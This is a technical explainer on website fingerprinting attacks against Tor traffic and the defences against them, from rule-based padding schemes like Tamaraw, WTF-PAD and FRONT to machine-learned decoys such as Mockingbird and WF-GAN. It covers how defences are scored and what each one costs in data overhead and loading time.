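# Machine-learned decoy traffic as a defence against website fingerprinting

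## How encrypted traffic reveals the website, and how defences are scored

Website fingerprinting identifies which website someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic, without breaking the encryption. Loading a web page produces a particular sequence of requests and replies, and encryption hides their contents but not their number, direction or timing. An eavesdropper who has recorded many loads of a page can train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones) to recognise that page in a stranger's traffic. Defences try to disguise the pattern by adding decoy packets, which carry no real data, and sometimes by delaying real ones. Since 2019 researchers have also used machine learning to design the decoys, and the more ambitious of these defences use a neural network to generate entire fake page loads whose pattern the real traffic then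 follows.

Most of the research concerns Tor, a free network of more than seven thousand volunteer-run relays that people use to browse anonymously. In *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang (2018) justifies this focus on the grounds that Tor is popular and is the hardest of the usable anonymity networks to fingerprint, so an attack that works on Tor tends to work on other privacy tools too.

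### What Tor hides and what it leaves visible

A Tor user's traffic passes through three relays on its way to a website: the guard (or entry), the middle and the exit. The user's software encrypts everything in layers, and each relay removes one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a relay's operator can therefore learn only which machines come immediately before and after that relay. The guard's operator sees the user's internet address and the exit's operator sees the destination, but nobody running a single relay sees both.

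Tor also packs the data it sends into fixed-size units called cells. *Preliminaries*, part of the specification from the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, sets the cell length at 514 bytes on current connections. Older connections used 512, a figure many papers still repeat. The Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)* requires the sender to fill any unused space in a cell with zeros and to send cells inside TLS, the ordinary encryption of the web, in a way that does not reveal their type. Equal sizes remove one clue for an eavesdropper and make decoys possible, because a dummy cell, which has no real content, looks the same from outside as a real one.

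The eavesdropper in this research sits between the user and the middle relay. *SoK*, a re-evaluation of nine defences by Mathews, Holland and colleagues, lists the possible eavesdroppers: someone listening to the user's wireless connection, someone who has broken into the router, an internet provider or employer, any network on the way to the guard, or a volunteer who runs the guard itself. All of them already know who the user is and want to know which website the user is visiting. They are passive, meaning they record traffic but never drop, delay or alter it.

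The guard's operator can separate pages that load at the same time, whereas an internet provider sees them mixed together (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026, *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*). Tor Browser opens a separate circuit (a chain of three relays) for each site in the address bar, and the guard can read the circuit number on every cell. Users also keep the same guards for months. Most studies avoid the mixing problem by assuming that the user loads one page at a time and that the attacker knows where each load begins and ends. That assumption favours the attacker, so a defence that works under it should do at least as well when browsing is messier.

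### A page load as a row of numbers

A trace records one page load as a list of cells, each with a time and a direction. By convention, +1 marks an outgoing cell, from the user towards the guard, and −1 marks an incoming one. Here is an invented trace of twelve cells.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
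| Direction | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The browser requests the page in two cells and receives three back. Those three contain a link to an image, so the browser requests it and receives it in four cells. It then sends one last small request and gets a small reply. A different page, with its images in another order or a large script near the top, would produce a different sequence of outgoing and incoming cells.

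A burst is a run of consecutive cells in one direction. Written as bursts, the same trace is 2, 3, 1, 4, 1, 1. The signs are unnecessary because the user's side always starts, so bursts in odd positions are outgoing and those in even positions are incoming. The burst sequence holds the same information as the row of signs but is shorter, which makes it convenient for a neural network to generate. It leaves out the times, so a defence that works on bursts has to deal with timing separately.

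Real page loads are much longer. The smallest page that Shadbeh and colleagues monitored took around 300 cells, and they cut every trace off at 5,000 cells.

### The attack, and the two worlds that test it

Nobody can record the whole web, so the attacker first chooses a set of pages to watch for, called the monitored set. The attacker then visits each page many times over Tor, labels the traces, and trains a classifier on them. Once trained, the classifier is used to label the victim's recorded traffic. Shadbeh and colleagues found that only 70 recordings of each page were enough for their best classifier to identify 90% of monitored visits while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. Researchers usually describe the attack as identifying websites, but their classifiers identify individual pages, a mismatch criticised in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*.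 On many sites, one page looks very different from the next.

In a closed-world test, the victim visits only monitored pages, and the score is accuracy, the share of traces that get the right label. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) puts the accuracy of the best neural-network classifiers on undefended traffic above 98%, in tests with about a hundred sites, where random guessing would score about 1%. The closed world is unrealistic for the ordinary web, but it is the easiest setting for an attacker, so a defence that holds up there has passed a hard test. It is nearly realistic for onion services, which are sites that exist only inside Tor. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) used a closed world to study them, partly because there are few enough for an attacker to fingerprint them all.

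An open-world test lets the victim visit other pages too, including pages the attacker has never seen. The classifier can then fail in more ways than accuracy captures. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of monitored visits that the classifier identifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of other visits that it wrongly flags as monitored. Wang separately counts wrong positives, where the classifier mistakes one monitored page for another, because the victim did visit a monitored page. On undefended traffic, with 100 monitored sites and 60,000 others, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Surakav*, measured true positive rates above 96% for the two strongest classifiers they tested, with false positive rates of 0.54% and 0.70%.

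### Why one per cent is a lot of false alarms

Those rates don't measure how often people visit monitored pages. Suppose a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% watches 100,000 page loads, 100 of them to monitored pages. It would correctly flag 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 95 out of 1,094, or about 8.7%. Catching all 100 visits would raise precision only to about 9%. To reach 90% at this base rate, the classifier would need a false positive rate of roughly one in ten thousand.

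Wang puts this into a single formula. If the user makes r ordinary visits for every monitored one, then

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR),

where TPR, WPR and FPR are the true, wrong and false positive rates. The same classifier (leaving out wrong positives) has a precision of about 90% when r is 10 and below 9% when r is 1,000. A precision figure without its r means very little.

In a sceptical critique, the Tor Project applied this arithmetic to a false positive rate of 0.2% and calculated that 18% of users would be falsely accused at least once after 100 page loads each, and 86.5% after 1,000. It also argued that repetition does not help the attacker, since a harmless page that resembles a target will resemble it every time. Wang answers that people return to the same pages, so an attacker whose alarms are mostly true can miss most visits and still succeed. Both arguments are sound,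 but which one applies depends on the attack's precision.

Wang's answer means that a drop in recall (the true positive rate) alone can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a defence cuts recall to 40% and leaves precision high. If visits were independent, an attacker would still have a 99.4% chance of identifying at least one of ten visits by the same person to a page. Visits to one page are probably not independent, so the true figure may be lower. The false positive rate therefore deserves as much attention as recall.

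Shadbeh and colleagues tested attacks on real Tor traffic passing through a guard they ran, without recording users' addresses or destinations. Their best classifier reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 at r = 10. Their published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.34%, so the same settings would give a precision of only about 21% at r = 1,000. An attacker could raise precision by requiring more confidence before each alarm, but this would lower recall. The base-rate problem therefore limits the attack but does not make it harmless, especially against someone who often visits monitored pages.

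### What a defence can do, and who has to help

A defence can send dummy cells, delay real cells, or split the traffic over several paths so an eavesdropper on one path sees only part of it. It cannot delete real cells or send them before the website has supplied them. Splitting adds almost no traffic, and Mathews and colleagues found it very effective against a single malicious guard. Splitting does not protect against an internet provider that carries all the paths, which is why most defences rely on dummies and delays.

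The user cannot do this alone, because most of a page load travels towards the user, and only a machine further along can add dummies to that stream or delay it. A relay beyond the eavesdropper has to remove the user's outgoing dummies and insert incoming ones. The middle relay is the natural choice because it is the first one whose operator does not learn who the user is. If the guard did this work, its operator would see the undefended pattern and could run the attack. Delays are harder for Tor to support than dummies, because both ends must queue cells and release them with precise timing.

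### Counting the cost

Data overhead is the number of dummy cells divided by the number of real ones. Time overhead is the added loading time divided by the undefended loading time. Suppose a user loads a small page of 500 cells in 4 seconds and a large one of 4,500 cells in 16 seconds. A defence adds 1,000 dummies to each load and increases the loading times to 5 and 18 seconds. Over both loads, it adds 2,000 dummies to 5,000 real cells, a data overhead of 40%. It also adds 3 seconds to 20 seconds of loading time, a time overhead of 15%.

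Gong and colleagues count this way, following earlier defence papers, and so does *Lightening the Load* (2025). *WFDefProxy* (2021), which built several defences as working software, instead computes the ratio for each load and then takes the mean. In the example above, the data overheads of the two loads are 200% and 22%, which average to 111%, and the time overhead comes to about 19%. The same defence could therefore have a data overhead of 40% in one paper and 111% in another because of the formula alone.

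Simulations, in which researchers edit recorded traces instead of running the defence, also tend to underestimate time overhead. *WFDefProxy* notes that simulations assume extra data causes no extra delay. On a live network, dummy cells compete with all users' real cells for the bandwidth that volunteers supply.

### Borrowing from adversarial machine learning

An adversarial example is made by taking an input x that a classifier labels correctly and altering it slightly, so that the classifier mislabels the new version, x′. The aim may be to get any wrong label or one chosen in advance. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for people to notice. For web traffic, the changes are added or delayed cells, and x′ counts as close to x if they add little overhead. Rahman and colleagues saw two advantages for defence. The changes can be small, which keeps the overhead low,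 and an example made to fool one classifier sometimes fools others, which could help when the defender does not know which one the attacker uses.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake samples, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Each network's mistakes are used to improve the other. If training goes well, the fakes become hard to distinguish from real samples. When a GAN is applied to traffic, the generator produces fake page loads.

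Either idea is hard to use as a defence because the attacker can build the classifier after the defender has decided how to alter the traffic. With adversarial examples the order is usually reversed, and an attacker crafts inputs to fool an existing classifier. Tor's code is public, so a website fingerprinting attacker can run the defence on their own page loads and train on the results. An attacker who does this is called retrained, while a static attacker uses a classifier trained only on undefended traffic. A defence can be much less effective against a retrained attacker. In a simulation by Gong and colleagues, one perturbation defence cut the true positive rate by over 94% against a static attacker and by 4% against a retrained one.

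Papers on website fingerprinting often call this retraining "adversarial training". In machine learning more broadly, the term means making a model more robust by repeatedly training it on adversarial examples made against that same model. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) tested both methods against its own defence and found that the broader method helped the attacker less than training on the defence's actual output.

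## Defences built on fixed rules, and the deep classifiers that beat them, 2012 to 2020

The first defences followed hand-written rules for when to send a dummy cell or delay a real one. Each design reflected a different guess about which part of a trace identifies the page. By 2020, attackers had defeated the low-overhead defences, and those that still worked added too much delay and traffic for Tor. Learned defences were an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

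### Tamaraw: constant sending rates

In 2012 Kevin Dyer and colleagues proposed BuFLO, which hides traffic patterns by sending packets of one size at a constant rate for at least a set time, using dummy packets whenever no real data is waiting. A page that takes longer than the set time still reveals its size, because the sending stops when the page finishes loading. In 2014 Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues closed this gap with Tamaraw, a defence they presented in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*.

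Tamaraw sends one outgoing packet every 20 milliseconds and one incoming packet every 6, because most of a web page's data flows towards the user. A real packet that arrives early waits for its slot, so a page that needs 1,500 incoming packets takes at least nine seconds. Once the page has loaded, both sides keep sending dummies until the count in each direction reaches a multiple of L, which Cai and colleagues set to 100. A load that would have ended after 1,437 incoming and 431 outgoing packets continues to 1,500 and 500.

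An eavesdropper then learns only those two rounded counts. Pages with the same pair of counts form a group, and an attacker can only guess among the s pages in a group, with a 1/s chance of being right. Each group therefore yields one correct guess on average, so the best possible accuracy over n equally likely pages is the number of groups divided by n. With a data overhead of about 130%, Tamaraw sorted 800 popular sites into 18 groups, which limits accuracy to 2.25%. BuFLO produced 553 groups at the same overhead, a limit of 69%. These limits hold against any classifier, but they assume that both ends know when a page has finished loading, which is hard to tell in practice.

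The price was high. In a test on 100 popular pages, Tamaraw had a data overhead of 123% and a time overhead of 320%.

### WTF-PAD: dummies in the silences

In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), Juarez, Imani and colleagues argued that Tor could tolerate extra data better than extra delay. Tor is already slow, and dummy cells never reach the exit relays, where its capacity is most limited. Their defence, WTF-PAD, adds padding without delaying real cells. It is based on adaptive padding, an older technique that disguises unusually long gaps in traffic.

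The user's software and a cooperating relay each run the same procedure. After every real cell, it draws a random waiting time from a table of the gaps that typically separate one cluster of cells from the next. If another real cell arrives first, the procedure forwards it at once and draws again. If the time runs out, the gap is unusually long, so the procedure sends a dummy and switches to a table of the much shorter gaps found inside clusters. It keeps sending dummies at these short intervals, imitating a new cluster of real data, until a real cell arrives or it draws "stop" instead of a time.

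Each table works like a bag of tokens. If a bag holds K tokens marked with a delay and k marked "stop", the average number of draws up to and including the first stop is

(K + k + 1) / (k + 1).

With 300 delay tokens and 32 stop tokens, this comes to 333/33, or about ten. A designer can therefore make the fake clusters about as long as real ones.

Juarez and colleagues tested WTF-PAD on 100 home pages, with 40 loads of each. It increased the data sent by 54% and added no delay. WTF-PAD cut the accuracy of the strongest attack of the time, which compared a trace with the most similar recorded ones, from 91% to about 20%. Tor's developers had already shown interest in adaptive padding, and WTF-PAD became a leading candidate for deployment.

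### Walkie-Talkie: two pages with one pattern

Wang and Goldberg (2017) designed *Walkie-Talkie* to give a guarantee like Tamaraw's with much lower overhead. It was meant to make the traffic of two pages look identical, so that even a perfect classifier could only guess between them.

A browser normally requests an image as soon as it finds a reference to it, while other data is still arriving. Under Walkie-Talkie, it waits until the servers have answered all its requests, then sends the next ones together, so the trace alternates between outgoing and incoming bursts. The software then pairs the page with a decoy and adds dummy cells until each burst is as long as the longer of the two pages' corresponding bursts. In the invented example below, page A is the twelve-cell trace from the previous section.

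| Burst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Page B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Sent for either page | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Page A needs three dummies and page B needs five, including two bursts made up entirely of dummies. Each page must serve as the other's decoy, and each pair should join a sensitive page to a harmless one. Wang and Goldberg reported a data overhead of 31% and a time overhead of 34%, nearly all of it from the turn-taking. They gave 50% as the maximum accuracy of any attack, including attacks that use timing.

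The scheme needs a database of burst sequences for possible decoys. At about 20 bytes per page, 100,000 pages would take only 2 MB, but somebody would have to collect the sequences and keep them current. Wang and Goldberg also added the dummies in simulation, to traces they had recorded with a turn-taking browser, and this shortcut turned out to matter a great deal.

### Deep Fingerprinting: a network that reads the signs

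Before deep classifiers, the best attacks relied on features that people had chosen. CUMUL (2016) computes a running total of the data in a trace, adding outgoing and subtracting incoming data, and gives it to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between classes. K-fingerprinting (2016) passes statistics about each trace through a large set of decision trees and matches traces that take similar paths through them.

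*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) trained a neural network directly on the sequence of packet directions, recorded as +1s and −1s, instead of on hand-picked features. Every sequence is 5,000 numbers long, so shorter traces are padded with zeros and longer ones are cut off.

The network is convolutional. Its first layer slides templates of eight numbers along the row, multiplying and adding at each position. A template of four +1s followed by four −1s gives its highest score, 8, wherever four outgoing cells are followed by four incoming ones. Training sets the numbers in the templates. Later layers apply new templates to the scores from earlier layers, so they respond to longer, more complicated patterns. After every second layer, a pooling step keeps only the highest of eight neighbouring scores, which lets the network recognise a pattern that has shifted by a few cells. The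 network has eight convolutional layers, with 32 templates in each of the first two and 256 in each of the last two. Three fully connected layers then turn the result into a probability for each site.

Image networks commonly use a function that turns every negative number into zero. Incoming cells are recorded as negative numbers, so this function would discard much of the information about them. In the first two layers, Sirinam and Juarez instead used a function that preserves negative values.

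Deep Fingerprinting used 1,000 recordings of each of 95 home pages, and its neural network took about an hour to train on one consumer graphics card. The network identified 98.3% of undefended traces, against 97.3% for CUMUL and 95.5% for k-fingerprinting. The gap was much wider on traffic defended by WTF-PAD. With every classifier retrained on that traffic, Deep Fingerprinting identified 90.7% of traces, k-fingerprinting 69.0% and CUMUL 60.3%. The nearest-neighbour attack on which Juarez and colleagues had based their headline result identified 16.0%.

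Sirinam and Juarez attribute WTF-PAD's weakness to how it places dummy packets. It disrupts some patterns at random and leaves others almost intact, and a convolutional network can find an intact pattern wherever it occurs. Larger training sets probably helped the attacks too, since k-fingerprinting had scored only 30% against adaptive padding in an earlier, smaller test.

In the open-world test, the attack on WTF-PAD had 96% precision and 68% recall, but with only about two ordinary visits for every monitored one. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 1.3%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 83% with ten ordinary visits per monitored one, and to about 5% with a thousand. WTF-PAD therefore still made broad surveillance harder, even though it failed to make pages look alike.

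Sirinam and Juarez told the Tor Project about their findings, and it expressed concern about WTF-PAD. *Tor circuit fingerprinting defenses using adaptive padding* (2021) reports the deployment of a framework based on WTF-PAD that can be used for a narrower purpose, disguising the circuits that users open to onion services.

The network reached only 49.7% accuracy against Walkie-Talkie, just under the defence's claimed maximum. But its two most probable answers included the right page 98.4% of the time, so an attacker who also knew something else, such as the user's language, could often tell which of the two was right. The low accuracy also depended on strict pairing, and it rose to 87.2% when Sirinam and Juarez let the software pick a new random decoy for each visit.

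### Tik-Tok: the same network with a clock

Many researchers had treated timing as too noisy to use. In *Tik-Tok* (2019), Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues multiplied each cell's timestamp by its direction and fed the result to the Deep Fingerprinting network. The twelve-cell trace would begin 0.00, 0.00, −0.31, −0.31, −0.32, 0.33. The change made no difference on undefended traffic, but it raised accuracy against WTF-PAD from 91.0% to 93.5%. WTF-PAD never delays real cells, so their timing is unchanged, and the network only has to learn which clusters are fake.

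Attack accuracy against Walkie-Talkie rose from 47.6% to 97.0%. Mathews and colleagues still list this as the best attack result, but it reflects the simulation more than the defence. The simulator kept real cells at their original times and gave dummies more or less arbitrary ones, so the attack could use timing to tell apart pages with identical bursts.

Rahman and colleagues built a working version of Walkie-Talkie and tested it on the live Tor network, where timing gave attackers almost no advantage. Both versions of the classifier scored about 73% when the test included monitored and unmonitored sites, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between training runs. On monitored sites alone, the Tik-Tok version scored 42%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. No attacker could rely on a classifier that erratic, but 73% was still above the 50% ceiling that Walkie-Talkie was meant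 to impose.

The defence failed because pages change slightly from one visit to the next, so a real burst is sometimes longer than the pattern allows, and the software can't delete real cells. Any defence of this kind faces the same problem. The live version also added a lot of overhead, because it waited for 300 milliseconds of silence to detect the end of a burst and paired sites without regard to size. On average, its data overhead was 2.2 times the original trace and its time overhead about ten times. Better pairing and shorter waits would reduce both, though Rahman and colleagues did not test by how much.

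### FRONT: random dummies at the start

Gong and Wang (2020), in *Zero-delay Lightweight Defenses against Website Fingerprinting*, returned to padding without delays. Their defence, FRONT, sends most of its dummy packets in the first few seconds of a page load, because they observed that this part reveals the most.

For each page load, the user's software picks a random number of dummies between 1 and a fixed maximum, and the middle relay does the same for the incoming direction. Each side then picks a random padding window, which controls how far the dummies spread, and schedules them mostly early in the load. The randomness is meant to hinder a retrained attacker, because loads of the same page differ in the number and timing of their dummies, which makes it harder for a classifier to learn what the loads have in common. The procedure needs neither a database nor WTF-PAD's tables of gaps.

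In Gong and Wang's tests, FRONT added 33% more data and protected better than WTF-PAD at the same overhead. Mathews and colleagues later adapted their classifiers' training to FRONT's noise. FRONT, with a measured data overhead of 48%, still protected clearly better than WTF-PAD, but the classifiers correctly identified 81.8% of visits in the closed world.

### How the scores have aged

These accuracies apply to particular home pages, recorded several years ago, and to an attacker whose training data closely matched the victim's traffic. Fung, Swisher and colleagues rebuilt the network at Stanford for *Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting*. On the original recordings, they came close to the earlier results for undefended traffic (96.1%), WTF-PAD (89.5%) and simulated Walkie-Talkie (46.1%). Against Tamaraw they got 26.1%, more than double the original 11.8%.

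They then recorded about 90,000 new loads of popular sites in March 2026. When trained and tested on these loads, the network identified only 48.0%. Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored about 1%, no better than chance.

The replication confirms that the attack needs fresh, matching data, but it is weak evidence that the attack itself has become less effective. The team used ordinary Firefox routed through Tor and had to estimate cells from packet sizes. Its traces had a median of 1,135 cells, against 4,022 in the old data, and the share of outgoing cells was nearly twice as high. These recording differences probably explain much of why the score was so close to chance. Shadbeh and colleagues' tests on real Tor traffic show that the attack still works well when the training data suits the target.

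### The dilemma in 2020

Mathews and colleagues compiled the closed-world figures in the table. The FRONT row comes from a different set of recordings, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 13.5% |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 16.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 97.0% (simulated, with unrealistic timing) |
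| FRONT | 48% | 0% | 81.8% |

Tamaraw's overhead varies widely with its settings and the traffic recordings used to test it. Wang and Goldberg measured 103% more data and 140% more loading time. Juarez and colleagues cut the data overhead to 38% by sending more slowly, but pages then took three times as long to load. Protection required either roughly doubling the traffic or more, or making users wait. Tor adopted none of these designs as a general defence for web browsing.

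In 2018, Sirinam and Juarez suggested using adversarial machine learning to choose the dummies. They also saw the main obstacle, which is that Tor's software must decide what to do with each cell before it knows how the rest of the page will load, whereas someone altering a photograph to fool a classifier has the whole picture to work with.

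## The first adversarial traces: Mockingbird and WF-GAN, 2019 to 2020

Mohsen Imani and Matthew Wright, who co-wrote Deep Fingerprinting, soon helped put this suggestion into practice. In Mockingbird, Rahman and colleagues add dummy cells to a page load until a neural network classifies it as a different page. WF-GAN, which another team published in 2020, trains a network to choose all the dummy cells at once. Both teams had to adapt methods developed for images.

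### Fewer ways to change a trace than an image

Traffic can be changed in far fewer ways than a photograph, where any pixel can be made a little lighter or darker. Cui and colleagues point out that no defence can reverse a cell's direction, because that depends on who sent it. Real cells also have to stay roughly in order, because a browser cannot request an image before it has received the page that mentions it. Dropping a real cell doesn't help, because the sender has to transmit it again, which slows the page and changes the traffic pattern in unplanned ways.

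Rahman and colleagues expressed these limits in terms of bursts. They treat a trace as a list of burst lengths, and the defence adds δᵢ ≥ 0 cells to burst i, whereas an image method can also subtract. If a classifier recognises a page by an unusually short burst, the defence can lengthen that burst. It cannot shorten an unusually long one, so it can only lengthen other bursts, which may not be enough to prevent recognition.

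The changes must also work on a live connection, where the user's software and the relay need the same plan in time to act on it. They must also work against an attacker who trains a classifier after the defence is in place.

### Why standard adversarial examples failed

Rahman and colleagues first tried a powerful method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published for images in 2017. For a trace x, it looks for the change δ that minimises

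‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = F(x′)ᵧ − (the highest F(x′)ᵢ among all other sites i).

F(x′)ᵢ is a classifier's score for site i, and y is the site the user visited. So f is positive while the correct site has the highest score and negative once another site has overtaken it. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and c sets the balance between f and ‖δ‖. The method uses the gradient to find which small adjustment to each burst would lower the total fastest, makes the adjustment and repeats.

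Rahman and colleagues computed the changes to the traces against a small network with three convolutional layers, at a data overhead of 62%. The small network's accuracy fell from 92% to 2% when it was static, meaning not retrained on defended traces. Under the same condition, Deep Fingerprinting, which was not used to compute the changes, fell from 98% to 3%, and CUMUL fell from 92% to 31%. Rahman and colleagues then retrained all three classifiers on defended traces. Deep Fingerprinting recovered to 97% and the other two to 91%, each within one percentage point of its accuracy on undefended traffic.

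Mockingbird's explanation is that following the gradient is predictable. Different loads of the same page resemble each other, so the search changes them in similar ways. The defended loads no longer look like the original page, but they still look like one another, so a classifier retrained on them can recognise the page.

### How Mockingbird picks its changes

Instead of this search, Mockingbird moves a trace towards randomly chosen traces of other sites. It still uses a trained network, called the detector, but only to decide when to stop. For each page load it does the following.

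1. It picks a random pool of traces from other sites and takes the one closest to the current trace as its target.
2. It lengthens every burst that is shorter than the target's corresponding burst, and leaves the others alone.
3. It checks the detector's confidence that the trace still belongs to the original site, and stops if this is below 1%.
4. If ten steps in a row have changed almost nothing, it goes back to step 1 and draws a new pool, keeping the dummies it has already added. Otherwise it repeats step 2.

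The amount added to burst i in step 2 is

δᵢ = −α × ∂D/∂bᵢ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where D is the straight-line distance between the two lists of burst lengths and α sets the size of the step. If tᵢ is the target's burst length, the formula works out as α × (tᵢ − bᵢ) / D for every burst that is too short. There is still a gradient here, but it is the gradient of the distance to a random target, and it does not depend on the classifier.

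The twelve-cell trace from earlier has bursts of 2, 3, 1, 4, 1, 1. If the target is 1, 5, 2, 2, only the second and third bursts are shorter than the target's. The distance D is √12, or about 3.46, so with α = 1 the first step adds 0.58 of a cell to the second burst and 0.29 to the third. (The search uses fractions, but the traffic needs whole cells.) If the steps continued long enough, the trace would approach 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 1, the pattern Walkie-Talkie would send for the same two pages. But Mockingbird can stop as soon as the detector is fooled, and it does not change the other page to match, so it does not guarantee that two pages look identical. Its protection depends on the next load of the same page moving towards a different target.

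Random targets alone did not give enough protection. Rahman and colleagues also tested a hybrid that kept the random targets, switching up to eight times, but moved traces towards each one by Carlini and Wagner's method. At a data overhead of 70%, a retrained Deep Fingerprinting network identified 65% of the hybrid's traces, at least 24 percentage points more than against the corresponding version of Mockingbird.

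### Two versions, two sets of results

The tests used the Deep Fingerprinting recordings of 95 home pages. Rahman and colleagues discarded very short traces and those that began with an incoming cell, which left 518 loads of each page. They trained the detector on half of these and defended the other half. They did the same with 83 pages recorded with a turn-taking browser like Walkie-Talkie's. In every test, the attacker was a neural network trained on Mockingbird's output, in a closed world.

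The abstract of the paper's first version, from 2019, reported that attack accuracy fell "to as low as 29%" with a data overhead of 56%. The table shows that these two numbers come from different experiments. Some tests drew targets from sites the detector had been trained on, and others from sites it had not been trained on.

| Version | Traffic | Targets | Data overhead | Deep Fingerprinting accuracy |
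|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | Familiar to the detector | 56.5% | 35.2% |
| First | Ordinary | Unfamiliar | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| First | Turn-taking | Familiar to the detector | 62.7% | 35.5% |
| First | Turn-taking | Unfamiliar | 73.5% | 28.8% |
| Final | Both | Both | 58% (ordinary traffic) | 42% to 58% |

The early version of Mockingbird cut the attacker's accuracy to 29% only with turn-taking, which slows page loads, and a data overhead of 73.5%. On ordinary traffic at the advertised overhead, the attacker's accuracy was 35% or 55%. The final version's figures supersede these. It reports 42% to 58% for the Deep Fingerprinting attack, presumably because Rahman and colleagues reran the experiments, and 62% for a stronger attack, Var-CNN, which uses a deeper convolutional network adapted from image recognition.

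Mathews and colleagues later listed 62.0% as the best attack accuracy against Mockingbird and credited that figure to *Tik-Tok*. The credit is probably a mistake, because Rahman and colleagues did not test Mockingbird in *Tik-Tok* and the figure matches the Var-CNN result. Mathews and colleagues did not rerun the defence.

Even at 62%, Mockingbird did much better than WTF-PAD at a similar overhead. The right site was among the attacker's top two guesses at most 72% of the time, against 95% for WTF-PAD and 97% for simulated Walkie-Talkie. Mockingbird moves each page load towards random targets, so the attacker is not left with one obvious alternative.

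The 62% is probably a low estimate of what an attacker could do. The simulation did not produce realistic cell timings, so the tests left out attacks that use timing. The attacker also had only a few hundred recordings of each page. Mathews and colleagues found that attacks on other randomised defences improved when they ran the defence many times on each recording, which gives the classifier more of the possible variations to learn from. An attacker could do the same with Mockingbird, though each variation would take some computing.

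### WF-GAN: a network that proposes the dummies

*WF-GAN*, by Hou, Gou and colleagues, uses a GAN to apply the gradient-based approach that Rahman and colleagues had abandoned. It divides the monitored sites into a source set, which the defence protects, and a target set, which it imitates. The defence uses three networks.

The generator takes the burst lengths x of a page load from the source set and outputs G(x), the number of dummies to add to each burst. A clipping step removes negative values and limits how many dummies any burst can receive, usually to ten. The discriminator learns to distinguish traces of source sites from traces of target sites, and the generator succeeds when the discriminator classifies its altered traces as target traffic. The third network is a website classifier that Hou and colleagues trained beforehand on undefended bursts. It provides feedback to the generator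 on whether an altered trace still gets the correct label.

The generator learns to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + a × L_fake + b × L_dist.

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's function, the margin by which the correct site outscores its nearest rival, and is zero once the classifier is wrong. L_fake is low when the discriminator classifies the altered trace as target traffic. L_dist is the total number of dummies, and the weights a and b scale the last two terms. The generator learns the mapping in advance, so it can defend a new trace in a single pass, whereas Mockingbird needs hundreds of rounds.

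Hou and colleagues split all of the Deep Fingerprinting recordings into three parts, using 80% to train a Deep Fingerprinting network, 10% to train WF-GAN and 10% for testing. The network correctly classified 98.2% of undefended traces. With fewer than 35 sites in the source set, it mislabelled about 90% of defended traces and assigned about 90% to sites in the target set. The high share assigned to target sites depends on having many more target sites than source sites. With 50 source sites and 45 target sites, the network assigned only 20% to 40% of traces to target sites, though it still mislabelled more than 90%.

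WF-GAN's data overhead was between 5% and 15%, or about 90 to 280 dummy cells for an average trace of about 1,840 cells. Earlier defences with comparable results all needed far more. WF-GAN also worked when Hou and colleagues trained the generator against a weaker classifier than the attacker's. Its success rate then fluctuated as the source set grew, but often stayed around 80%.

Hou and colleagues never retrained the attacking network on WF-GAN's output, so all of these results are for a static attacker. They compared their 90% success rate with 50% for Walkie-Talkie, but the Walkie-Talkie figure came from an attacker who had trained on defended traffic. Rahman and colleagues' abandoned first attempt also did very well against a static attacker, cutting Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy to 3%. WF-GAN's generator learns from the same kind of gradient and, unlike Mockingbird, takes no random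 input, so two similar loads of a page should receive similar dummies. A retrained attacker would very likely undo most of its protection. The low overhead therefore doesn't show that WF-GAN is more efficient than Mockingbird.

### The whole page before the first cell

In both defences, the number of dummies for the first burst depends on the last burst, an obstacle that Sirinam and Juarez had foreseen. Mockingbird measures the distance between two complete lists of bursts, and WF-GAN's generator takes a complete list as its input. This causes no difficulty in simulation, because the researchers have the finished recording. Hou and colleagues do not discuss how their defence would run on live traffic.

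Rahman and colleagues' main proposal is a database of recent burst sequences for sites of interest. Special Tor servers would collect the sequences and send them to users, together with ready-trained detectors. Before each visit, the user's software would run Mockingbird on the stored sequence for that page to plan the length of each burst. It would then send the relay the planned size of the next burst, hidden inside dummy cells.

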